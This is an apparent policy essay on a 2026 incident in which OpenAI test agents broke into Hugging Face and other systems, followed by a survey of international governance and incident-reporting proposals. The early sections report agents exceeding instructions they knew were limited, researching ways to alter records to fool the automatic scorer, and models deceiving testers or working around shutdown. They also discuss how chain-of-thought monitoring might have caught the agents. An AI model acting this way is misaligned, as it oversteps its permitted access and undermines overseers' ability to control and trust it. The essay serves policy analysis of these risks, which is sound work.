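Nobody disputes whose agents broke in, but people disagree about what sort of failure it was. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, sorts the early reactions into three groups. Some people admired the models' skill, others took it as proof that AI is becoming uncontrollable, and a third group, many of them security specialists, blamed OpenAI for a badly built test.

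Klonick, a law professor, sides with the third group. So does the computer scientist Cal Newport, who argues that hacking is what such a test is for and that the real issue was "OpenAI's sloppiness" (Newport). In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Kyle Ryan of the security firm Pensar called the incident "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". He was also criticising Hugging Face, the victim, whose tools had spotted the attack but hadn't alerted a person in time.

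OpenAI's own report gives this view a good deal of support. The company had software that monitors models' chains of thought but had not used it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software of its public product.

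The August findings also suggest that the agents did more than follow instructions. Their instructions restricted them to one specified flaw in one program. Several wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. A few refused to join in. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

The agents would have caused no harm outside the network if they had kept to their instructions or if the network had been properly sealed. That makes the cause clear enough for an engineer but awkward for a treaty drafter, because the leaky network calls for rules on how companies run their tests, while the agents' behavior calls for limits on the models themselves.

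It is unclear whether the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Satter and Seetharaman write in *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks* that OpenAI reported "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers" and did not reply when asked whether that meant there was some. The investigators saw agents researching ways to alter their records, but the agents' aim was to fool the automatic scorer. It is also unclear how far particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

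### Four kinds of incident

A break-in is only one form an AI disaster could take. The first row of the table is based on the July case, while the other three are more speculative because they are based on comparable events that did not involve modern AI.

| Incident | Cause | Reach | Visibility | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents breaking into computer systems | Clear if the developer opens its logs, otherwise hard to prove | Any connected system, though perhaps only a few companies | Low until a victim or developer speaks up | Hours or days |
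| Help with a biological attack | The attacker may be hard to find, and AI's share harder to prove | Worldwide if the disease is contagious | Very high once people fall ill | Days or weeks |
| Cascade in finance or infrastructure | Quick to find if one supplier failed, slow if many programs interacted | Several countries at once | Immediate | Minutes or hours |
| Slow, diffuse harm | Many causes and no single culprit | Almost everywhere | Low unless somebody measures it regularly | Years |

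AI agents can break into systems faster than governments can follow. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in hours, while a human hacker would have needed weeks, according to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

A biological attack would put the most pressure on governments to cooperate, but they might not respond by acting on AI. Governments still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and the FBI took almost seven years to settle on the scientist it held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. Even if the police caught an attacker and found conversations with a chatbot, the developer could argue that the same information was in textbooks. With a culprit identified, governments would probably respond with measures against terrorists, as they did in September 2001, or with tighter control of laboratories. An AI body would be a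 less obvious response unless the chat records showed that the attacker could not have carried out the attack without the model.

Cascades vary more in how quickly their cause is found. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, and the company identified the cause the same day. The American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 was over within an hour, but regulators needed almost five months to explain it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London whom the regulators' report had not mentioned. A crash involving AI trading programs from a dozen firms would be more like the flash crash, but it would hit several countries at once, and the Financial Stability Board already exists to deal with the consequences.

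Slow harm is the hardest kind to build an international body around, because no particular day stands out. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a gradual loss of human oversight. In its account, models deceive their testers or work around shutdown, and companies often dismiss the early signs as "glitches". The researchers propose five levels of severity, so that officials can see a trend without waiting for a disaster. The ozone layer is a somewhat encouraging precedent because scientists could measure a slow loss and name its cause, but AI has no such measurement yet.

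### Do warning shots work?

The fast cases support people who expect an agreement only after a crisis. The American offer to share oil and the nuclear accident treaties came only after a shock. The arguments for them had hardly changed, but officials could no longer treat the danger as hypothetical.

AI safety researchers have faced the same disbelief. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had often dismissed the idea of models acting against their users' wishes as science fiction. A real attack that nobody ordered is stronger evidence against that objection than a forecast. The incident also led OpenAI, which calls it a "warning shot", to change its practices. By late August the company required monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and its largest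 planned training run was on hold.

Others doubt that AI incidents will ever be clear enough, and the July incident is a strong argument for their view. Conditions for investigating it were close to ideal, since the model belonged to one company, the records survived and the company co-operated, yet the account of the motive changed after five weeks. With an uncooperative developer or a hostile government, investigators would have far less evidence. Wijk and colleagues note that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no sign in the records at all, so the most worrying incidents could be the hardest to detect.

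This is a serious objection to any rule that requires proof of why a model misbehaved. It is a weaker objection to a duty to report, because governments can require a company to announce a break-in before anyone understands it. The drafters of the 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents met in July, weeks before Soviet experts explained the Chernobyl accident in Vienna.

People may also explain away a clear incident, and many tried to do so with this one within a week. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects replies its writer received on social media, which claimed that the attack was a marketing stunt, that programs have no intentions, or that the models were imitating hacker stories in their training data. The writer answers that a company gains little from showing that it cannot control its product, and that a victim hardly cares whether the program intended the attack.

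Klonick argues that people may accept that the incident happened and still draw the wrong lesson, because the company describes it first. OpenAI's July statement emphasized how capable its models were, and Klonick thinks this steers politicians towards kill switches for overpowerful machines instead of audits, liability and incident reports for ordinary firms that cut corners. Klonick wrote a month before the full reports, and the claim that somebody had merely "left the door open" now looks too simple. But the worry about competing remedies was justified, because the problem had, in Kingdon's terms, arrived without an agreed solution. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted more open models for defenders, while the campaign group ControlAI wanted an international ban on superintelligent AI.

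An incident that people first explain away can still cause alarm later. When the investigators published their findings in August, the attack turned out to be larger and stranger than the July accounts had suggested, and alarmed messages began circulating within hours, according to Platformer. After an accident at a power plant, attention usually fades while the experts work, but in this case a good investigation revived it.

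Finally, a warning shot may be unnecessary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation on its own, but that several alarming events had now added up. In April Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, presented Mythos, a model able to find weaknesses in much of the world's software. American officials were worried enough to restrict Anthropic's models in June, before the attack on Hugging Face and without any disaster. If demonstrations of ability can move governments to act, waiting for people to be harmed is cruel and pointless. The Montreal Protocol partly supports this view, because its target date was set before the news of the ozone hole.

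Concern can focus on the wrong risks, though. The American measures in June dealt mainly with models that companies were releasing to the public. About 95% of the agents in the July attack were running a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Wallich pointed out that most existing AI rules do not cover what companies do with models internally.

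## Did the AI incidents of 2026 lead governments to found a new body?

By 5 December 2026, almost five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, governments had not founded an international body for AI. More than twenty leaders had asked for one, or for talks about one. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, had asked other governments not to create one.

Meanwhile, in September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health scheme, in June. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the American stock market regulator.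 Researchers at an independent laboratory found these intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed.

Görgen is a sharp critic of the AI companies, though OpenAI confirmed the American cases. The attack on Hugging Face had harmed almost nobody outside the United States, but the Medicare break-in crossed a border. By September, then, the AI case at least partly met this condition for a quick agreement.

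Governments and companies then produced six texts or proposals in three months. None created a legal duty, an international staff or a common budget.

| Date (2026) | Text or proposal | Who backed it | Who was missing | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | G20 ministers' statement and Carolina Principles | All G20 members | Nobody | A preference for existing rules |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries (21 a day later) and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | A request to "explore" an institution |
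| 29 September | White House pledge | President Trump and heads of large AI companies | Every other government | Advice to companies, "morally binding" |
| 9 November | Paris Call | 6 states and 10 companies on the first day, 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders two weeks later | The United States, China, Google and Meta, on the first lists | Voluntary promises |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | No list of signatories reported | An appeal to begin talks |
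| 30 November | Manchester Compact | Britain | Everybody else, so far | Four proposed safeguards |

### Washington's case against new bodies

The United States chaired the G20 in 2026. Before technology and trade ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

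A day later the ministers agreed on a joint statement and the Carolina Principles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling it "a historic moment of unity". The principles are softer than the American request. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), governments should use existing rules for each sector where appropriate and introduce new ones only for novel considerations. This discourages a new regulator but doesn't rule one out.

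Washington had several reasons. One was concern about delay. C4IP (2026), a group that campaigns for intellectual property rights, praised the G20 for recognising what is lost by delaying or forgoing innovation as well as the risks, and linked this to competition with China. American officials also thought that existing regulators could handle most uses of AI. A third reason was sovereignty. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that in September 2025 the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

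Kratsios told G7 ministers in Montreal that complete deregulation would not bring the full benefits of AI, Fox News reported. By September 2026 the administration had finished but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. It was also debating an AI version of FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, thought the Americans were ending up with many of Europe's safeguards anyway (Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026)).

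The American position also suits American business. Rozen and Whittington point out that nearly all of the biggest AI companies are American and want either less regulation or a hand in writing it. But the argument has some merit apart from those interests. American authorities already have legal power over most of the companies concerned, and could act against them long before an international body was ready to. The weakness is that countries such as Australia have no say in how Washington uses this power.

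### The September call

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September, just before the UN General Assembly's week of speeches. The Dutch government published it the next day with one more country listed. Norway and Finland headed the list, which also included Germany, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the large AI powers that did not join.

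The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. They asked governments to co-ordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models crossed agreed levels of capability.

The signatories gave three main reasons. AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in their tests and entered real systems without permission. Scientists and company heads were warning that AI development might outpace governments' ability to manage the risks. And the signatories wanted countries in every region to have access to the expertise needed to judge a model, which few have on their own.

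Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey had accepted the Carolina Principles nineteen days earlier. They could reasonably argue that software that breaks into a health system on its own is a "novel consideration". The G20's wording evidently had not settled the question.

### The Security Council

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. It had the quickest route to creating a new body. Within 17 days of the September 11 attacks in 2001, it had created the Counter-Terrorism Committee and imposed binding obligations on every UN member. Such a resolution needs the consent of all five permanent members, including the United States and China. The Paris Call, written seven weeks after the meeting, cites it as groundwork but does not mention a resolution.

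Leaders were paying attention to AI. About 135 of them raised it at the General Assembly that week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre welcomed the speeches but asked for practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

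### The companies' pledge

On 29 September about twenty executives and investors had lunch at the White House, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. The company heads and President Trump signed a document there. According to Görgen, it recommends that companies control their models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor, who reports to an independent committee. Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports. Trump, who saw "tremendous self-policing" among the companies, said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory matters.

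Self-policing seems to have helped after Three Mile Island, when American utilities founded an institute to inspect nuclear plants. But its inspectors came from outside the plant they were examining, and they had the backing of a federal regulator. An auditor who reports to the board of the company that hired them is in a much weaker position.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a body since July, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would define how companies report incidents. They hope to launch it by early 2027. It would be closer to the utilities' institute, and would be set up nearly as quickly. It would still be an association of companies, and it is unclear how it would fit with the White House pledge.

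### The Paris Call

Around 50 people took part in President Macron's talks on 9 November, in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, including OpenAI, which developed the attacker, and Hugging Face, the victim. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

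Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which most existing rules do not cover. Governments promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to give whistleblowers confidential channels.

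The signatories promised less on an international body than the September leaders had asked for. They recognised the value of stronger incident reporting and "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but set no date for the exploring and named no office to do it. The French text (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)) includes verification among the urgent aims and the Canadian one does not, so some wording was apparently still changing on the day.

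CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call could not be enforced (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), which is true of the current text. Macron later suggested making acceptance of its principles a condition for market access. A large market could then bind American companies without Washington's signature, but lawmakers would first have to write the condition into law.

### Bridgetown and Manchester

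More than 250 delegates attended the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados (Tan, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted them to finish within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

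Guterres argued that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, spoke for countries that buy AI but have little influence on its rules. She wanted buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency, and thought a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados.

The summit also issued a Call to Action urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The demand is understandable after COVID-19, when poorer countries waited for vaccines that others had bought, but it also widens the negotiation. In 1975 the oil conference France had proposed became a conference on development as well, and it ended without an agreement on oil prices.

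Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026. He wants governments to agree on human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks, reporting of incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the compact as a proposal that other governments have yet to support. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to present standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

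The institute has staff, and the latest budget set aside £500 million for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, but both the institute and the money are national. Burnham's main asset is the G20 chair, which Britain takes over for 2027. In September he offered Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the European Union, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

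G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources* (2026) reported in July that the Americans had cut back the agenda. A British plan for AI has little chance there, though it may have a better one once Britain sets the agenda.

### Five months on

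The energy agency took thirteen months to found, so it would be premature to call the AI response a failure.

| | Energy agency, March 1974 | Nuclear treaties, September 1986 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after five months | Twelve governments committed, officials negotiating in Brussels | Both treaties adopted | Declarations and a request to begin talks |
| Sponsor | The United States | The Soviet Union, among others | Norway, Finland, France, Britain, the UN secretary-general |
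| Host | The OECD, after American resistance | The IAEA | None agreed |
| Draft | A list of options from OECD experts | Two sets of IAEA guidelines | Voluntary commitments, with British standards to come |

The Paris Call came four months after the break-in, and the Washington communiqué came four months after the embargo. The ministers in Washington appointed a group of officials, who started work within a month, but the Paris signatories appointed nobody, so it is hard to count the Call as a decision to act.

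The European Commission and Germany sponsor the AI proposals and would pass the earlier test for a powerful sponsor, but no sponsor controls what the other governments need. In 1974 the United States had oil to share, and in 1986 the Soviet Union could promise to report accidents in its own reactors. In 2026 the government of the country with the most frontier developers is the main opponent of the proposals.

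China is a doubtful alternative sponsor because it favors the UN, the host that Washington likes least. Its delegate told the G20 ministers that the UN should be the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The UN has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, which first met in July, but no AI agency comparable to the IAEA. The Financial Stability Board deals only with finance, though its chair has called cyberattacks that use AI the most immediate threat to financial stability.

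Drafting an agreement is a further problem. The Paris signatories still had to "align on incident classification", so they had no agreed definition of a serious incident. The September leaders also wanted standards and verification. After Chernobyl, countries took eight years to agree on similar rules for reactor safety, and they dropped the compulsory parts.

The September call, the Paris Call, Guterres's speeches in Bridgetown and the Manchester Compact all ask for independent evaluation and more openness about serious incidents. Incident reporting is closer to the 1986 duty to warn, and Washington could accept it without accepting a new body. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the United States has been exploring something similar with China, a possible hotline on AI. Australia would not have learned about Medicare any sooner through a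 hotline between Washington and Beijing.

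## What could be prepared before the next AI incident?

All six bodies that were created quickly had a host institution and an existing draft. Governments can arrange both in advance, though they cannot control which countries an accident will hurt. Several groups have therefore proposed arrangements that governments could prepare before the next AI incident, ranging from a promise to warn other countries to a worldwide ban on training more powerful models.

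### Treaties on the shelf

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements that officials would draft in calm times and governments would adopt after a crisis changed the politics. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigerators. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. No disaster changed their minds, so the case is better evidence that a draft can stay usable for years than that it will work in a crisis.

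Under this plan, states would agree early on the scope and the main duties, and leave enforcement and cost-sharing until later. The text would come in modules, so negotiators could pick the ones that suited the crisis. States would also agree on "red lines", meaning AI risks that none of them should accept. If a model helped design a biological weapon, for instance, governments would already have agreed how to report it.

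A text written in advance may not fit the incident that occurs, as with the energy agency's sharing formula in 1979. Writing the text in modules reduces this risk, but someone still has to guess which modules will be needed. Postponing the hardest questions can also backfire, as WHO's members have found with the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

This problem affects a duty to report less, because a warning is useful whatever the remedy turns out to be. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents alongside the treaties on aviation and shipping. An AI version could keep the convention's structure, but several articles would need rewriting.

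### What counts as an incident

Article 1 covers certain nuclear facilities and any release from them that could matter for another state's safety. An AI version could list the most capable models, including those a company is only testing, since a model that OpenAI never meant to make public did most of the hacking in July. An equivalent for a radioactive release is harder to find.

Existing AI laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred. California's law has thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, counts only if it leads to death, injury or damage. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in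 fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI reported it to the European Union's AI Office, but it is unclear whether EU law required this.

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need an international response, those that merit an alert, and those that need neither. Three events would trigger a response before anyone had confirmed harm:

- a model helping someone to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
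- the theft of a model's weights
- a developer losing control of a model

This follows WHO's rules, under which a state must report even a single case of smallpox. Acting early matters because the developer who sees the danger usually cannot see the harm that follows, as Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* For other incidents, the criteria are whether similar ones have happened, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is reversible. A near miss can also lead to an alert.

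The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for a response and two for an alert. The other three were screened out, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which many governments would probably want to hear about. The criteria worked best for sudden, serious incidents in which AI's role was clear. The team chose the incidents itself, so this was more a search for gaps than an independent test.

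If the definition is too broad, officials will get more reports than they can handle. European rules on computer failures at financial firms use measurable thresholds as a compromise, such as 100,000 affected clients or effects in two member states. An AI agreement could put its three automatic triggers and a few such figures in an annex that members could amend by vote. Rules written in haste would then be easier to correct than the vague trigger in the nuclear convention.

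### Who must report, and to whom

Article 2 of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility to warn other countries. With AI, the company usually knows first, and its government may know nothing. No federal law clearly requires American companies to report when their agents break out, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The United States would therefore struggle to keep a promise to warn others about AI incidents without a new law, so such a promise would require more of the country than the nuclear one did in 1986.

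It may also be unclear which company should report. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and the public learned of this almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment. If the developer and the tester are in different countries, each government could leave the warning to the other, as Russia and Ukraine can with the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Requiring both governments to report would be safer, since a duplicate report does little harm. The developer of an open-weight model may not see the incident at all, so the duty would have to fall on any government that finds evidence of it, including the victim's.

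Warnings could go to the affected states and a central office, as under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The easiest part to copy would be Article 7, which provides for a list of authorities that can receive warnings at any hour. Such a list would have helped Australia, which learned of the Medicare break-in through a public mailbox.

The United States and China have begun to set up such an arrangement. The Americans proposed an alert system in talks in September, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Within days the two presidents had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The American text calls them "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). By mid-November neither government had said publicly which incidents would count, who would staff the channel or what would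 follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in October to share reports of AI failures and near misses across borders. It would start with common categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The pilot could become a basis for later AI agreements, as the IAEA's voluntary guidelines did for the nuclear treaties. If its categories work, the two big powers could adopt them instead of writing their own.

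### How soon

Article 2 requires a warning "forthwith" and sets no deadline. The newer rules for AI companies are more precise.

| Rule or proposal | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
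| Just Security's proposal for national AI institutes | 24 to 48 hours |

The EU figures come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and the last row comes from Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

A deadline would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI went public a day after it traced the attack to its own agents. In the Australian case, a 72-hour limit would have brought the warning about four weeks earlier. OpenAI had waited to finish its investigation and later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The 1986 convention avoids this delay by separating a brief first warning from the detailed data that follow.

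Any reporting deadline has to start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI, for example, missed intrusions into American government websites. Requiring companies to monitor for incidents would close this gap, but it would also regulate how they run their tests. Governments would probably agree much faster to a promise that covers only reporting.

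### What may stay secret

Under Article 5 of the convention, other states may use the data freely unless the sender provided them in confidence. An AI version would need a similar rule. A first warning could be short, covering what the system did, which computers it reached, whether it had stopped and how others could detect it. It wouldn't need to include the model's weights or training data, which matters because Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to weights.

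A warning about an AI incident could help the next attacker, a danger the nuclear drafters did not face. If a report describes a software flaw that nobody has fixed, officials should see it before the public does.

Companies also fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts in London, describes a dilemma in which punishment discourages disclosure but purely voluntary systems miss serious harm. The EU code addresses this by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. This is a sensible rule for a treaty too, as long as it does not protect a company from the consequences of the incident itself.

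Military systems would almost certainly be exempt from the reporting duty. In 1986 the nuclear powers kept the reporting of weapons accidents voluntary, and the American and Chinese governments have at least as much reason to insist on the same for AI. The exemption would be a serious gap, but without it probably neither country would join the treaty.

### Choosing a host

No existing organisation is as good a fit for AI as the IAEA was for nuclear accidents.

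| Possible host | Members | Technical skill | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | About ten governments | High, since institutes test leading models | Yes | No |
| OECD | Mostly richer countries, though more than 50 have adopted its AI principles | Good on definitions, with a common framework for reporting incidents | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | A panel of experts, and a dialogue open to all UN members | Scientific advice, with no emergency staff | A UN member, but opposed to a UN role | Yes |

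The OECD has experience hosting the International Energy Agency. But China is not an OECD member and would have little reason to send it reports of its companies' failures. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents, which would suit China more than it would the United States.

The network of institutes looks the most practical host, because a warning is of little use unless somebody can understand it. China has a counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Network, which could join for this purpose alone. The agreement could even start without a host. A list of contact points would be enough at first if states warned each other directly, as they can under the 1986 convention. Smaller countries would lose most from a long delay in choosing a host, since they rely on a central office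 to pass on warnings and explain them.

### A rapid-response network

Just Security proposes that the institutes, besides receiving warnings, form a standing network that includes China and have a binding duty to exchange incident data whenever harm crosses a border. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose cross-border response teams, but would begin with allies that already share intelligence. That would be quicker, but it would leave out China, the country most likely to have the relevant records after an incident with a Chinese model.

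Just Security's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which began generating thousands of sexualised images of real people, including minors, every hour in December 2025. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, and xAI blocked such images only where they were illegal. The case is weak evidence for a warning system, because governments knew about the images within days. They lacked common rules, which faster data exchange would not have supplied.

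A response network would be more useful after a break-in, when the first task is to find out what happened. Many organisations have untested plans for AI incidents, according to The Future Society, whereas the nuclear industry holds regular drills. Institutes could start joint exercises now without a treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal powers in a crisis. The Future Society points out that companies voluntarily let the institutes examine unreleased models, and might stop if the institutes gained enforcement powers. Leaving enforcement to national regulators would protect this access, but the regulators would need a quick way to get the institutes' advice.

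### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most ambitious text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a full draft treaty with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, with other states joining over time. The main rules concern computing power:

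1. The treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many.
2. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring.
3. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.
4. Members would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

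Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry, risking leaks through inspections and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Disagreement about the size of the risk matters more than any clause in the draft, because readers who think it is far smaller will weigh the drawbacks differently.

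Judging by the thirteen earlier proposals, the treaty would be slow. It demands a great deal from governments and needs both main powers to work. *AI Dialogue with China*, by the American think tank R Street, shows how strong the resistance in Washington would be. R Street welcomes crisis channels with China but warns against enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up.

The draft could still be useful later, even though it lacks support today. The IAEA's Board rejected treaties on warning and assistance in 1979, and governments adopted both in 1986. But this draft will go out of date faster than those did, because better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations. Somebody would have to keep revising the thresholds.

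Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting. Chips are spreading and AI may soon speed up its own development, so monitoring could become much harder in the years before a crisis prompts governments to act. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached in advance. Governments can agree on a duty to report without waiting for a crisis. Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and they could settle its thresholds and staffing at their next meeting.
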